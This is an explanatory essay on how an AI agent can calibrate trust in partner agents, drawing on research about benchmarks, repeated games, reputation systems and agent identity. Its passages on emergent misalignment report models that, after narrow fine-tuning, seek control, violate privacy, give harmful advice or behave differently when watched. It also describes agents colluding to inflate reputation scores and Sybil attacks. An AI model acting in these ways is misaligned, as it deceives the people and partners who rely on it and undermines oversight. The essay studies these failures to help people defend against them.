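Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find what models' benchmark scores have in common. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much of the rest as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark that Epoch AI lists for it, so it looks like general capability. The second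 was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. One underlying ability may drive all the scores, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Both explanations would produce much the same scores, though Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities.

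The difference between these explanations matters to A when a task is unusual. If B has one underlying ability, its skill should extend to an obscure type of filing that no developer had in mind. If B has many separate abilities, its skill may not extend that far, even though it does well on every published test.

The models in that ranking, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to GPT-5, are now old, but newer models still perform unevenly across tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 readily bought useful audits in Chu and Huang's scenarios but rarely divided work in a way that let it learn about its partners. A trustor who had seen only its audit decisions would have expected it to divide work better than it did.

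Even a perfect correlation between the tasks wouldn't be enough for A to decide whether to check B's work, because it shows only which models do better than others, and A's threshold is for how often B is right. B could be the best of twenty agents at both tasks and still get a third of its interpretations wrong. The common factor is a good reason to try B first, but not to use its interpretations unchecked. A would also be judging B's ability by a category, the model it runs on.

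### Does good or bad conduct carry over?

A also believes that B *will* do the task properly, and this belief may carry over to new tasks differently from A's belief about B's ability. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) asked 400 people whether to let a simulated drone act on its own or give up points to take control. Participants first saw how it searched for targets. They then made the same choice for mapping, which required the same photographic ability but different priorities, and for firefighting, which required a new ability but the same attitude to risk. Their decisions depended on what they had inferred about the drone's ability and intentions, as well as their overall trust in it. Xie and colleagues conclude that people seem to carry judgments of ability and intention over to new tasks separately.

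The distinction is useful for A too. B's extractions may show that it reports missing figures instead of guessing, which would be just as valuable in interpretation. But willingness can also vary with the task. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it depends partly on preferences and the effort a task takes. The paper's example is a human teammate, but an agent might also read a short filing carefully and skim a long one.

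For language models, the most direct evidence that behavior on one task can spread to others comes from research on emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on harmful or incorrect examples of one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

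When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. What spread was therefore apparently connected with why the model seemed to be writing the code. This is a problem for A, which usually sees B's output but not the reason for it.

A similar experiment used data closer to B's work. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the model towards honesty by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. Its honesty score rose to 74.6% or 79.4%, depending on the method, but between 20% and 25% of its answers were still misaligned. An agent can therefore pass a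 test of one kind of good conduct and fail a test of another.

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads so widely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces it to a pattern of internal activity, linked to a persona, that the model had before fine-tuning. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding it to a model without fine-tuning raised the share to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence that several kinds of bad conduct can have a common cause, but it comes from one model with 14 billion parameters.

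Other results suggest that the damage is uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied across questions, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave harmful recommendations. The paper also argues that researchers can't yet choose between the competing explanations, because each has support from a different combination of models and data.

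A learns more from B's bad conduct than from its good conduct. If B invents a figure and presents it as coming from the filing, whatever caused this may also affect B's interpretations, so A should check those more. But the cause could be narrower, such as an instruction to favour one company. A misread digit is a weaker warning, because it may show only a lack of skill.

Good conduct is weaker evidence because a misaligned model behaves well most of the time. If 6% of a model's answers are misaligned and each answer is independent, the model has a 54% chance of giving ten acceptable answers in a row. The experiments also don't show that training a model to behave well on one narrow task makes it behave well on others.

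### What A can carry over to the new task

A can extend its trust in B to extraction tasks that require no more of any capability than those B already does reliably. If B reliably finds debt figures in the notes to a filing, it can probably find the number of employees on the first page, and occasional random checks should be enough. This assumes that A has judged the requirements correctly. A might overlook, for example, that moving from digital filings to scans could require a capability that B's earlier tasks did not.

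A should keep a separate record of B's interpretations, and probably use a different threshold for relying on them. Suppose A loses 4 units by checking an interpretation and 80 by using a wrong one. A should then rely on B only if its trust in B's interpretations is above 0.95. If that trust starts at 0.5, A needs to see 19 correct interpretations in a row. If A treats B's whole extraction record as equivalent to one correct interpretation, as in the case of a single shared ability, it needs to see 18.

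The checks should cover conduct as well as skill. A could include a filing with too little information to judge the company's debts, and see whether B admits this or invents an answer. A could also include a case where the honest conclusion is unwelcome to the client. B's extraction record may not include any cases like these.

If B's operator fine-tunes it, A should recheck B on every task, including those unrelated to the training. The experiment with risky financial data shows why it would be unsafe for A to keep trusting B's extractions just because the new training only concerned, say, investment advice.

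## What does trust need in order to outlast a single job?

Once A finishes its report, it has a record of B's extractions and perhaps of a few interpretations. The record will help with next quarter's report only if something like the same B is available and A knows how to use what it has stored.

### Trust without a history

Many teams work together only once. Surgical teams, rescue teams and cockpit crews may consist of people who have barely met but must depend on one another at once. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and colleagues, 1996) called this "swift trust". *Models of Interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) summarises the conditions for it. Members keep to the roles they have trained for and try to behave predictably in them. The roles follow professional standards that everyone knows. Members come from a small labour pool, where bad conduct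 would become known, and their tasks make them moderately dependent on one another.

In *How to create trust quickly*, Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2021) tested possible sources of swift trust by asking 172 project managers about their last completed project. Managers reported more early trust in their teammates if roles had been clear and if they expected to work with the same people again. Only these two factors predicted trust in all three qualities identified by Mayer and colleagues, which are ability, benevolence and integrity. A good reputation predicted trust only in ability. Certificates and professional memberships predicted none of the three once the analysis allowed for other factors. But the managers answered from memory, and a successful project may make its roles seem clearer in hindsight.

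Swift trust depends partly on trust in institutions. A nurse can rely on a surgeon she met that morning because a medical school trained him and a hospital checked his licence. Certificates may have made no difference in the survey because employers had already screened everyone on the team. A can trust a new partner for the same reason if, for example, a marketplace tested the partner first.

Swift trust also breaks easily. *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams*, a set of case studies of online teams, found it "very fragile and temporal". One reason is that a new partner has no record to offset a first mistake. If A expects nine figures in ten to be right and so starts with parameters of 9 and 1, one error lowers its trust from 0.90 to 0.82.

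### Trust that grows with experience

Lewicki and Bunker's *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships* treats trust between two people as partly a product of their history. As Lewicki and colleagues describe the model, working relationships begin with calculus-based trust, in which each side weighs the relationship's benefits against what it could gain by cheating. Many go on to develop knowledge-based trust, in which each side knows the other well enough to predict its behaviour. A few reach identification-based trust, in which each side shares the other's aims and can act on the other's behalf.

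Knowledge-based trust requires behaviour to be predictable, but not necessarily good. A colleague who says seven o'clock and always arrives at half past seven is easy to plan around. If B always leaves the last three zeros off its figures, a tally would count every figure as a failure, but A could multiply each one by a thousand. A can therefore learn things from a long relationship that a success rate doesn't show.

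Some relationships never pass the first stage because neither side needs more. A dry cleaner's customer wants only clean clothes at a fair price, and A may want only correct figures from B. The evidence that people move through the stages in order is mixed. One questionnaire study distinguished all three kinds of trust, although they were moderately correlated. Later studies failed to confirm calculus-based trust as a separate kind, but one that followed relationships over time found that trust did develop.

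*Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* argues that the two kinds of trust in its title come from different processes. On this view, a successful first job doesn't by itself turn swift trust into knowledge-based trust. A has to learn about B in particular, and constant checks can get in the way. Lewicki and colleagues note that managers who monitor employees closely may learn little about how they would behave otherwise. If B knows which figures A will check, B's record shows only how it works when watched, a problem that random checks avoid.

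### The shadow of the future

The managers' answers suggest that people trust teammates more if they expect to meet them again. Game theorists explain this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate (R) and 1 each if both defect (P). If only one defects, it gets 5 (T) and the other gets 0 (S).

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which uses these payoffs, explains why knowing which round is last undermines cooperation. In the last round, neither agent has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

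If the game has no known end, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. Cooperation is worthwhile if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

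The left side of the first inequality is the value of cooperating forever. The right side is the value of cheating once and then getting 1 point in every later round. With these payoffs, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and cheating is worth 14.

Now suppose that after each round there is a 0.5 chance that B's operator replaces B, and that A loses the old record. A can retaliate only if B is still there. What happens after a replacement doesn't depend on whether B cheated, so it doesn't affect B's choice. The relevant factor is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the 0.5 needed for cooperation. If we leave out the rounds after a replacement, cooperating is now worth 5.45 points to B and cheating 5.82, so cooperation fails. It would survive if the chance of replacement were no more than about 0.44. An operator can also replace an agent on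 purpose to escape a bad reputation, although in *Tempting the Agent* (2026) the agent then has to rebuild its whole track record.

Keeping the record isn't always enough. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that repeated interaction may not support cooperation if agents don't care about the reputation of their future continuations. B's operator may still care because it could lose customers, but that threat works only if the operator can change how B behaves.

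Experiments have produced mixed results on whether language models cooperate more when the future matters more, as the theory predicts. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), most models cooperated more when the discount factor was higher, especially models built for reasoning. In *CoopEval* (2026), the probability of further rounds made no difference to cooperation in repeated games. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), when each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini models always defected, as the theory predicts, while OpenAI's models always cooperated.

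More memory doesn't reliably help either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much history models could see in four games. In one game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time with no history, 0.2% with a history length of 1, 99.3% with 3 and 0% with 5. In another, it almost always cooperated at every length. Such jumps are hard to explain by what the partner did. A therefore can't assume that the prospect of future work will keep a language-model partner honest, or that the partner will cheat without it.

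### How far a shared goal helps

A shared goal reduces the need for a threat. Suppose each agent values a point for its partner at 0.2 of a point of its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3.6 to B, cheating 5 and mutual defection 1.2. The minimum discount factor B needs to cooperate falls from 0.5 to 1.4/3.8, or about 0.37, so a discount factor of 0.45 is enough. If B valued A's points at more than two-thirds of its own, it would cooperate even in a single round. In the original example, B gains nothing from a wrong figure, so A doesn't need to threaten B.

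But B may share A's goal only because its instructions for this job say so. Perrault and Wilder distinguish an agent that helps a partner because their goals agree from one that values the partner's success for its own sake. Only the second would be expected to keep helping if their interests diverge. To tell these motives apart, they suggest varying whether the partner will learn what the agent chose. If B works less carefully when A can't find out, its good conduct depends at least partly on what A might do in return. They also warn that changing how a task is framed can greatly change how current models behave, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

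A shared goal also doesn't replace the record, because A still needs to know how good B is at the work. If B's operator replaced B after every ten figures and A started a new record each time, A would have to check at least nine of every ten figures, even if every new agent meant well.

### Is it still the same partner?

*How to Count AIs* (2026) compares an AI agent to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced it plank by plank. An agent might begin as one version of Claude and later receive new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), new instructions and a new conversation. Developers can also copy an agent, which leaves two candidates for the original.

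Philosophers disagree about what the individual is. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists candidates described by David Chalmers: the model, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" (the model as it runs in one conversation), or a thread of instances that continue the conversation in turn. These views differ when a service sends some questions to a standard model and others to a reasoning model. On the virtual-instance view, which the paper favours, one such conversation can involve several minds. A's practical problem is that B's 18 correct figures might all have come from a model that won't handle the next filing.

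A can leave open what B is, but it needs to ask separately who is responsible for B's work and how well B will do it. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats an agent's identity, memory and code as what persists, and allows the model and server to change. An authorised successor can then take over unfinished work, though this doesn't guarantee that it will behave as before.

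In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) proposes a stricter rule for evidence of ability. If a provider changes the model behind an agent, all earlier evidence expires and the agent has to pass new tests. If the evidence is merely old, a trustor can discount it or check again. Both proposals can be right, because after a model change B may still owe A the figures it promised last week, even though its old success rate no longer applies.

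The same reasoning suggests how A should treat its records after different changes:

| What changed | Record of B's ability | Record of B's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the server | Keep | Keep |
| Nothing that A knows of, but months have passed | Discount | Discount |
| B lost its memory of earlier jobs | Keep for general skill, void for A's own conventions | Discount |
| B has a new tool for reading tables | Void for tasks that use the tool | Keep |
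| B has new instructions | Discount | Void |
| B's operator fine-tuned it | Discount heavily and recheck every task | Void |
| B runs on a different model | Void | Void |

New instructions affect conduct more than ability because they can give B another principal without changing how well it reads. Memory loss mainly affects ability. B can still read a balance sheet, but may have forgotten that A wants financial years rather than calendar years.

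If B's operator copies B, both copies can start with B's record, because the same model produced it. They should have separate records afterwards, but some errors will count against both. For example, if one copy misreads a common table format, the other probably will too, but confusion caused by something in one copy's own conversation may not affect the other.

A also has to choose how to discount. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which describes a reputation system for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, shrinks both parameters of the beta distribution in proportion. After 18 correct figures, the parameters are 19 and 1. Halving them gives 9.5 and 0.5, so trust is still 0.95, but one error now lowers it to 0.86 instead of 0.90. This suits a partner that has been idle, but it would be risky after the partner is updated, because A would keep using its figures without checking them.

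Voiding the record is safer, but A then has to check at least nine more figures. A third method is to estimate the chance that the update changed anything important. Suppose A thinks there is a 0.8 chance that B is as good as before and a 0.2 chance that A knows no more about B than about a stranger. A's trust is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, so it should check the next figure. If that figure is right, Bayes' rule raises A's trust to 0.92. If it is wrong, trust falls to 0.50, because an error is much more likely if the update did change B. A's trust therefore recovers quickly after a harmless update and drops sharply after a harmful one, but A needs some experience of past updates to choose the 0.8.

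All of this depends on A knowing that something changed. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that established reputation methods assume fairly stable identities and don't directly deal with replaced code. Mittal notes that a provider can silently swap the model behind an unchanged description. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) distinguishes what a system preserves from the evidence its user receives, and warns that a surviving account and chat history don't establish complete continuity. If B's operator doesn't announce its updates, A should always keep some random checks.

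### Knowing whom to trust, and acting on it

An agent with stable partners and an accurate record may still fail to use what it has learned. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* with TASMAN, a series of negotiations between language-model agents.

Five parties negotiate over a project, such as a drone delivery service. They must settle five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum total it should accept. In each round, one party proposes a deal and the others vote. A deal needs four of the five votes, counting the proposer's own. If no deal passes within 15 rounds, the game ends without agreement. One party secretly wants no agreement and disguises its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. Every game has at least seven deals that would satisfy all four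 honest parties, and they can pass one without the obstructer's vote.

The same parties play 20 games. Between games they forget the negotiations and keep only a trust score from 0 to 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating the scores:

- In the beta method, the model counts good and bad conduct, such as a kept commitment or an unexplained reversal. A program then applies Jøsang and Ismail's formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
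- In the rubric method, the model scores each party on five measures, including how often its vote decided a failure and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities.
- In the free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria.

The main results cover Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both in reasoning mode. The other models either agreed almost every time even without trust scores or often accepted deals below their minimum. In the main setting, two of the honest parties were hard bargainers, who hold out for more than their minimum. By the fifth game, agents gave the obstructer the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method. Over all the games, the free-form method worked best for Gemini (about 98%) and worst for Grok (75% to 89%). The rubric worked best for Grok (96% to 97%) and worst for Gemini (74% to 77%). The beta method reached 90%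 to 95% for both.

These rates measure ranking, and the scores themselves could be misleading. Under the beta method, the obstructer's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to a stranger's, while honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. Agents reported far more good conduct by honest parties than bad conduct by the obstructer.

Sarker and colleagues then compared agents that received only their scores with agents that also received instructions on how to use them in proposals and votes. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement, including a second setting with only one hard bargainer:

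| What agents received | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 45.5 |
| Beta scores | 53.0 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 35.5 |
| Rubric scores | 48.5 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 37.0 |
| Free-form scores | 47.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 45.0 |
| Beta scores and instructions | 50.5 | 50.5 | 46.0 | 68.5 |
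| Rubric scores and instructions | 45.0 | 52.0 | 42.5 | 58.0 |
| Free-form scores and instructions | 47.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| Scores fixed at 0.5, and instructions | 41.5 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 49.0 |
| Random scores and instructions | 46.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 55.5 |

Scores alone never raised agreement significantly. The largest gain with instructions was 23 points, from 45.5% to 68.5%, for Grok with one hard bargainer. Gemini's largest gain was 16 points, and it had no significant gain with two hard bargainers. The last two rows show that the instructions helped only when the scores contained real information about the parties.

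Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of trust the trust-agreement gap. Let α be the probability of agreement for a model with trust scores τ and instructions I on how to use them. The gap is

$$\Delta = \sup_{I'}\, \alpha(\tau, I') - \alpha(\tau, I)$$

The first term is the highest probability that any instructions I′ could achieve with the same model and scores. Nobody can try every set of instructions, but any set that works better shows that the gap is at least as large as the improvement. To measure this, the researchers gave Grok instructions and replayed the scores it had formed without them. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0% for beta scores, from 37.0% to 65.0% for rubric scores and from 45.0% to 61.5% for free-form scores. With two hard bargainers, the gains were only 3.5 to 8 percentage points and could be due to chance.

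The largest of these gaps, Grok's 30.5 points, is partly due to a low starting point. Grok reached agreement 10 points less often with beta scores alone than with no scores, so its gain over having no scores is 20.5 points. Still, the replay shows that better use of the scores caused most of the improvement. Forming new scores under the instructions changed agreement by between −7 and +7 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

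In about 90% of the failed Gemini games with trust scores and two hard bargainers, an honest party proposed a deal that met every honest party's minimum, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the obstructer. For Grok, the share was up to 48%. A deal can survive only one rejection, so if the obstructer is sure to vote no, every honest vote is decisive. The hard bargainer's private reasoning shows that it usually knew who the obstructer was, but that in only 0.8% of cases it recognised that its own vote was decisive. Some agents took the obstructer's expected rejection as proof that the deal would fail however they voted.

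With instructions, Grok's hard bargainers were more likely to settle because they expected the obstructer to keep blocking. Gemini ignored or set aside its trust scores in 74% to 94% of its decisive rejections, which helps explain why more accurate scores helped it less. Most of Chu and Huang's models also gained little from knowing a partner's exact reliability.

The experiment had one obstructer, and every party kept its identity for all 20 games, so it didn't test whether scores stay valid after a party is updated or replaced. A real partner's record would be harder to use. A can reduce the problem by storing a rule with each score, such as "use B's figures from digital filings unchecked while trust is above 0.9, and recheck after any update". A program can then apply the rule, as Robinson and colleagues' program did with advisers' records, so A doesn't have to interpret the score each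 time.

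## Can an agent trust a stranger on the word of others?

So far, A has judged its partners mainly from its own records. Suppose some of next quarter's filings exist only as scans, which B reads badly. B recommends N, an agent A has never worked with, and reports that N gets nine out of ten figures right. A has to decide how much to trust B's word.

### Why trust doesn't simply pass from one agent to the next

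A relation is transitive if it carries along a chain. If Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, then Alice is taller than Carol. If trust worked this way, A could trust N because A trusts B and B trusts N.

*Trust and Transitivity* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2010) describes a case where trust does not pass from one agent to another. Someone trusts a doctor as a doctor, and the doctor trusts a mechanic as a mechanic. If the doctor knows nothing about cars and is often swindled by mechanics, her patient has no reason to trust the mechanic. The patient trusts her medical work, but the recommendation depends on her judgment of mechanics. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore add the condition that agent A can adopt agent B's trust in agent N only if A believes that B is good at evaluating others at the task. This is more plausible if B does the same task itself, though an agent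 can do a task well and still judge others badly.

Even if B knows exactly how good N is, it may exaggerate, for example because the same company operates both. The 18 correct figures in A's record are good evidence about B's work, but weak evidence about its judgment or its honesty as an adviser.

*DCI* (2026), a method for rating open-source software packages, adopts a rule that Jøsang and Pope based on part of this distinction. The last link in a chain must be functional trust, which is a direct belief about someone's work. Earlier links can be referral trust, which is trust in someone's recommendations. To trust N through B, A needs referral trust in B, and B needs functional trust in N.

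Even if B recommends N accurately and honestly, N may not do as well for A. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that N may work hard for B out of friendship or gratitude, which gives N no reason to do the same for A. If N works for anyone who pays, A can expect the same effort. B may also be making up for N's weaknesses. In one of their examples, John trusts Mary to organise a scientific meeting, and Mary delegates the registrations to Peter. John shouldn't delegate the registrations directly to Peter unless John could step in, as Mary does, when something goes wrong.

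A can also rely on N without knowing it, if B quietly passes the scans to N. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argue that accounts of trust in computer security needn't accept this, because it lets B add to A's assumptions without A's consent. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) similarly argues that each agent in a chain has agreed to trust only the one before it. A can protect itself by requiring B to name anyone it passes work to.

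### What 0.8 times 0.9 assumes

A common shortcut multiplies the trust values along the chain. If A's trust in B's recommendations is 0.8 and B's trust in N is 0.9, the product is 0.72. This is the chance that B's recommendation is sound and that N then gets the figure right. It leaves out the chance that N gets the figure right even though B's recommendation was worthless. If z is N's success rate in that case, A's trust in N should be

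$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2z$$

| N's success rate if B's recommendation is worthless | A's trust in N |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.1, the reverse of B's estimate | 0.74 |
| 0.5, as for any stranger | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |

The simple product assumes that N always fails when B is wrong. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (2017), which concerns networks of connected devices, uses a formula that gives 0.74 because it treats a bad recommendation as the opposite of the truth. That would suit an adviser who lies, but if B was only guessing, 0.82 is more reasonable.

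The difference grows with the length of the chain. Ten links of 0.9 give a product of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Multiplying along a long enough chain would make A nearly certain that N will fail, although hearsay passed along twenty links should leave A expecting of N what it would expect of any stranger.

The calculation also assumes that both values concern the same task. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* allows the inference only if the experience behind both links covers every characteristic of the new task. If B has tried N only on typed tables, A can't use B's 0.9 for handwritten notes. When several chains lead to N, they may give different trust values. *Trust transitivity in social networks* (2010) describes a very simple method, using only the chain with the highest trust, but this means one favourable chain can override ten unfavourable ones.

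A can do better by keeping a record of how B's recommendations turn out. Suppose 60% of the agents that read scans are good, with a success rate of 0.95, and the rest are poor, with a success rate of 0.5. An agent picked at random then has a 0.77 chance of getting a figure right. If B recommends 90% of the good agents and 20% of the poor ones, and it recommends N, then by Bayes' rule N has a 0.87 chance of being good, and A's trust in N is 0.89. If a second, equally accurate witness judged N independently and also recommended it, A's trust would rise to 0.94, above its threshold of 0.9. A witness that only repeated B's opinion would leave it at 0.89. If B recommends everyone, A's trust in N stays at 0.77.

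### Four sources of evidence

Witnesses are only one source of evidence about a stranger. FIRE, a model that Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt published in 2006, combines four:

- **Direct experience** is A's own record of N.
- **Roles** give A rules about what to expect, such as that agents from its own company are usually reliable. This is a form of category trust.
- **Witnesses** are other agents that report their experience of N.
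- **Certified references** are signed ratings that N has collected from earlier partners and shows to A itself.

References save A the trouble of finding witnesses, but N chooses which ones to show. If N has had twenty clients and pleased five of them, it can present five excellent references.

FIRE averages the scores from the sources, weighting each by how much A values that kind of source and how reliable its evidence is in this case. Suppose A has no experience of N. A's rule about roles gives 0.80 with a weight of 1, witnesses give 0.70 with a weight of 2, and references give 0.95 with a weight of 1. The average is 3.15/4, or 0.79. If N then delivers ten correct figures, A's own record gives 11/12, or 0.92. With a weight of 4, that raises the average to 0.85.

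Averaging is a cautious way to combine references and witness reports, since both may come from the same clients. But an average can never exceed its highest input. If two independent witnesses each justify a trust of 0.89, their average is still 0.89, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.94.

### One score for everyone

In a large network, A may not know anyone who has worked with N. EigenTrust, an algorithm that Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives every agent a single score that draws on everyone's ratings. Each agent i subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with agent j from its satisfactory ones, which gives s<sub>ij</sub>. It replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1:

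$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}$$

All agents start with equal scores. In each round, every agent passes its score on to the agents it trusts, in proportion to these shares, and an agent's new score is the sum of what it receives:

$$t_j^{\text{new}} = \sum_i c_{ij}\, t_i$$

Suppose A has given jobs only to B and has had 18 good results. B has had ten good results each from A and N, and N has had four each from A and B. A did its jobs for them without learning who the client was. A therefore passes its whole score to B, while B and N each split theirs equally between the other two agents.

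| Round | A | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.458 | 0.208 |
| Final | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.222 |

A now has a score of 0.222 for N, and an agent's ratings count for more if others trust it. All the scores add up to 1, so in a network of a thousand agents the average would be 0.001. A can therefore use the scores to rank agents, but it can't treat 0.222 as the chance that N gets a figure right or compare it with its threshold of 0.9. The division also removes information, because A would pass its whole score to B even if B had delivered 100 good figures and 82 bad ones.

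The score doesn't distinguish between tasks either. N would have the same score whether its ten good results for B were translations or scanned tables. EigenTrust also gives more weight to the ratings of agents that do good work, regardless of how well they judge others, which is the same mistake as asking the doctor about mechanics. Separate scores for each task would help, but each score would rest on fewer ratings, as with separate tallies.

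Colluding agents can exploit the iteration. Suppose N and another agent, M, rate only each other. B still passes half its score to N, but N and M pass nothing back. Over many rounds, the pair ends up with the entire total, leaving A and B with zero. EigenTrust counters this by returning part of the total in every round to agents known to be honest from the start. If A and B share a fifth of the total in each round, N and M end up with 53% of it. If A and B share half, N and M end up with 21%. However, someone has to choose the trusted agents, and giving them a larger share makes everyone else's ratings count for less.

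### Why an agent might help a stranger

A stranger may also be able to do the work but have no reason to do it well. In a long relationship, A can retaliate against a partner that cheats. If A and N will never meet again, any penalty has to come from others.

Nowak and Sigmund analysed this in 1998 as *indirect reciprocity*: an agent that helps one stranger later gets help from another, who knows of its reputation. Suppose that in each round every agent has one chance to give help and one to receive it. Help costs the giver c and is worth b to the recipient. Everyone helps unless it knows that the recipient is selfish, and the chance of knowing the recipient's reputation is q. A cooperative agent earns b − c. A selfish agent pays nothing and still gets help from anyone who doesn't know its reputation, so it earns (1 − q)b. Cooperation pays better if

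$$b - c > (1-q)b, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q > \frac{c}{b}$$

If help costs 1 and is worth 4, agents need to know a stranger's reputation more than a quarter of the time.

This assumes the reputations are accurate. Suppose agents know a partner's reputation half the time, but 20% of the reputations they know are wrong. A cooperative agent then gives and receives help 90% of the time and earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while a selfish one gets help 60% of the time and earns 2.4. If 30% are wrong, the cooperative agent earns 2.55 and the selfish one 2.6. A moderate increase in false reports can therefore make selfishness the better strategy, even if agents hear just as much about each other.

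*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reputation can sustain cooperation between language-model agents. In its system, RepuNet, each reputation includes the agent's identity, the setting, its role, a description in words and a score from −1 to 1. Unlike EigenTrust, RepuNet keeps some of the context. After an encounter, agents update their opinions of each other and of their own standing, and decide whether to stay in contact. They may also gossip. An agent can drop a contact after hearing bad gossip, but it can't gain a contact it has never met through good gossip. Agents make all of these decisions guided by prompts, without a formula for trust.

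Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a resource-sharing problem and an investment game. They report that cooperation lasted in all three with RepuNet and collapsed without it. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off those that exploited others. Removing any one component of RepuNet reduced cooperation and sometimes led to collapse. Because agents could also choose their partners, these results don't show what reputation can do alone.

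They also found that the agents, unlike people, preferred to share good news. This can mislead a listener that counts reports. Suppose N is right 70% of the time, and its clients pass on half of its successes but only a tenth of its failures. After 100 figures, A hears of 35 successes and 3 failures. The beta formula then rates N at 36/40, or 0.90, even though A should always check N's work.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* objects that RepuNet relies on altruistic agents at the start, so its results may not apply to a population that is entirely self-interested. The paper's own system, ALIGN, uses self-interested agents that exchange open-ended messages instead of scores. Messages can include information that scores leave out, such as why an agent refused to help. An agent that refuses to help a known cheat, for example, would look selfish if others saw only a count of its refusals.

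### False identities and new names

A witness can lie about N more effectively by pretending to be several witnesses. In a *Sybil attack*, one operator controls many identities and has them support each other. Suppose five agents recommend N, each apparently as accurate as B and independent of the others. Bayes' rule would raise A's trust in N to about 0.95. If N's operator controls all five, A has learned nothing, so its trust should stay at 0.77.

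An operator can also escape a bad reputation by giving its agent a new name. Friedman and Resnick showed in 2001 that if new names are free, newcomers have to be at a disadvantage. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, cheating a cooperative partner earns 5 points instead of 3. If others treated newcomers like established agents, a cheat could earn 5 points every round by changing its name each time. To deter this, newcomers must lose enough to cancel the extra 2 points. If the loss comes in the next round and the discount factor is 0.9, it has to be at least 2/0.9, or about 2.2 points.

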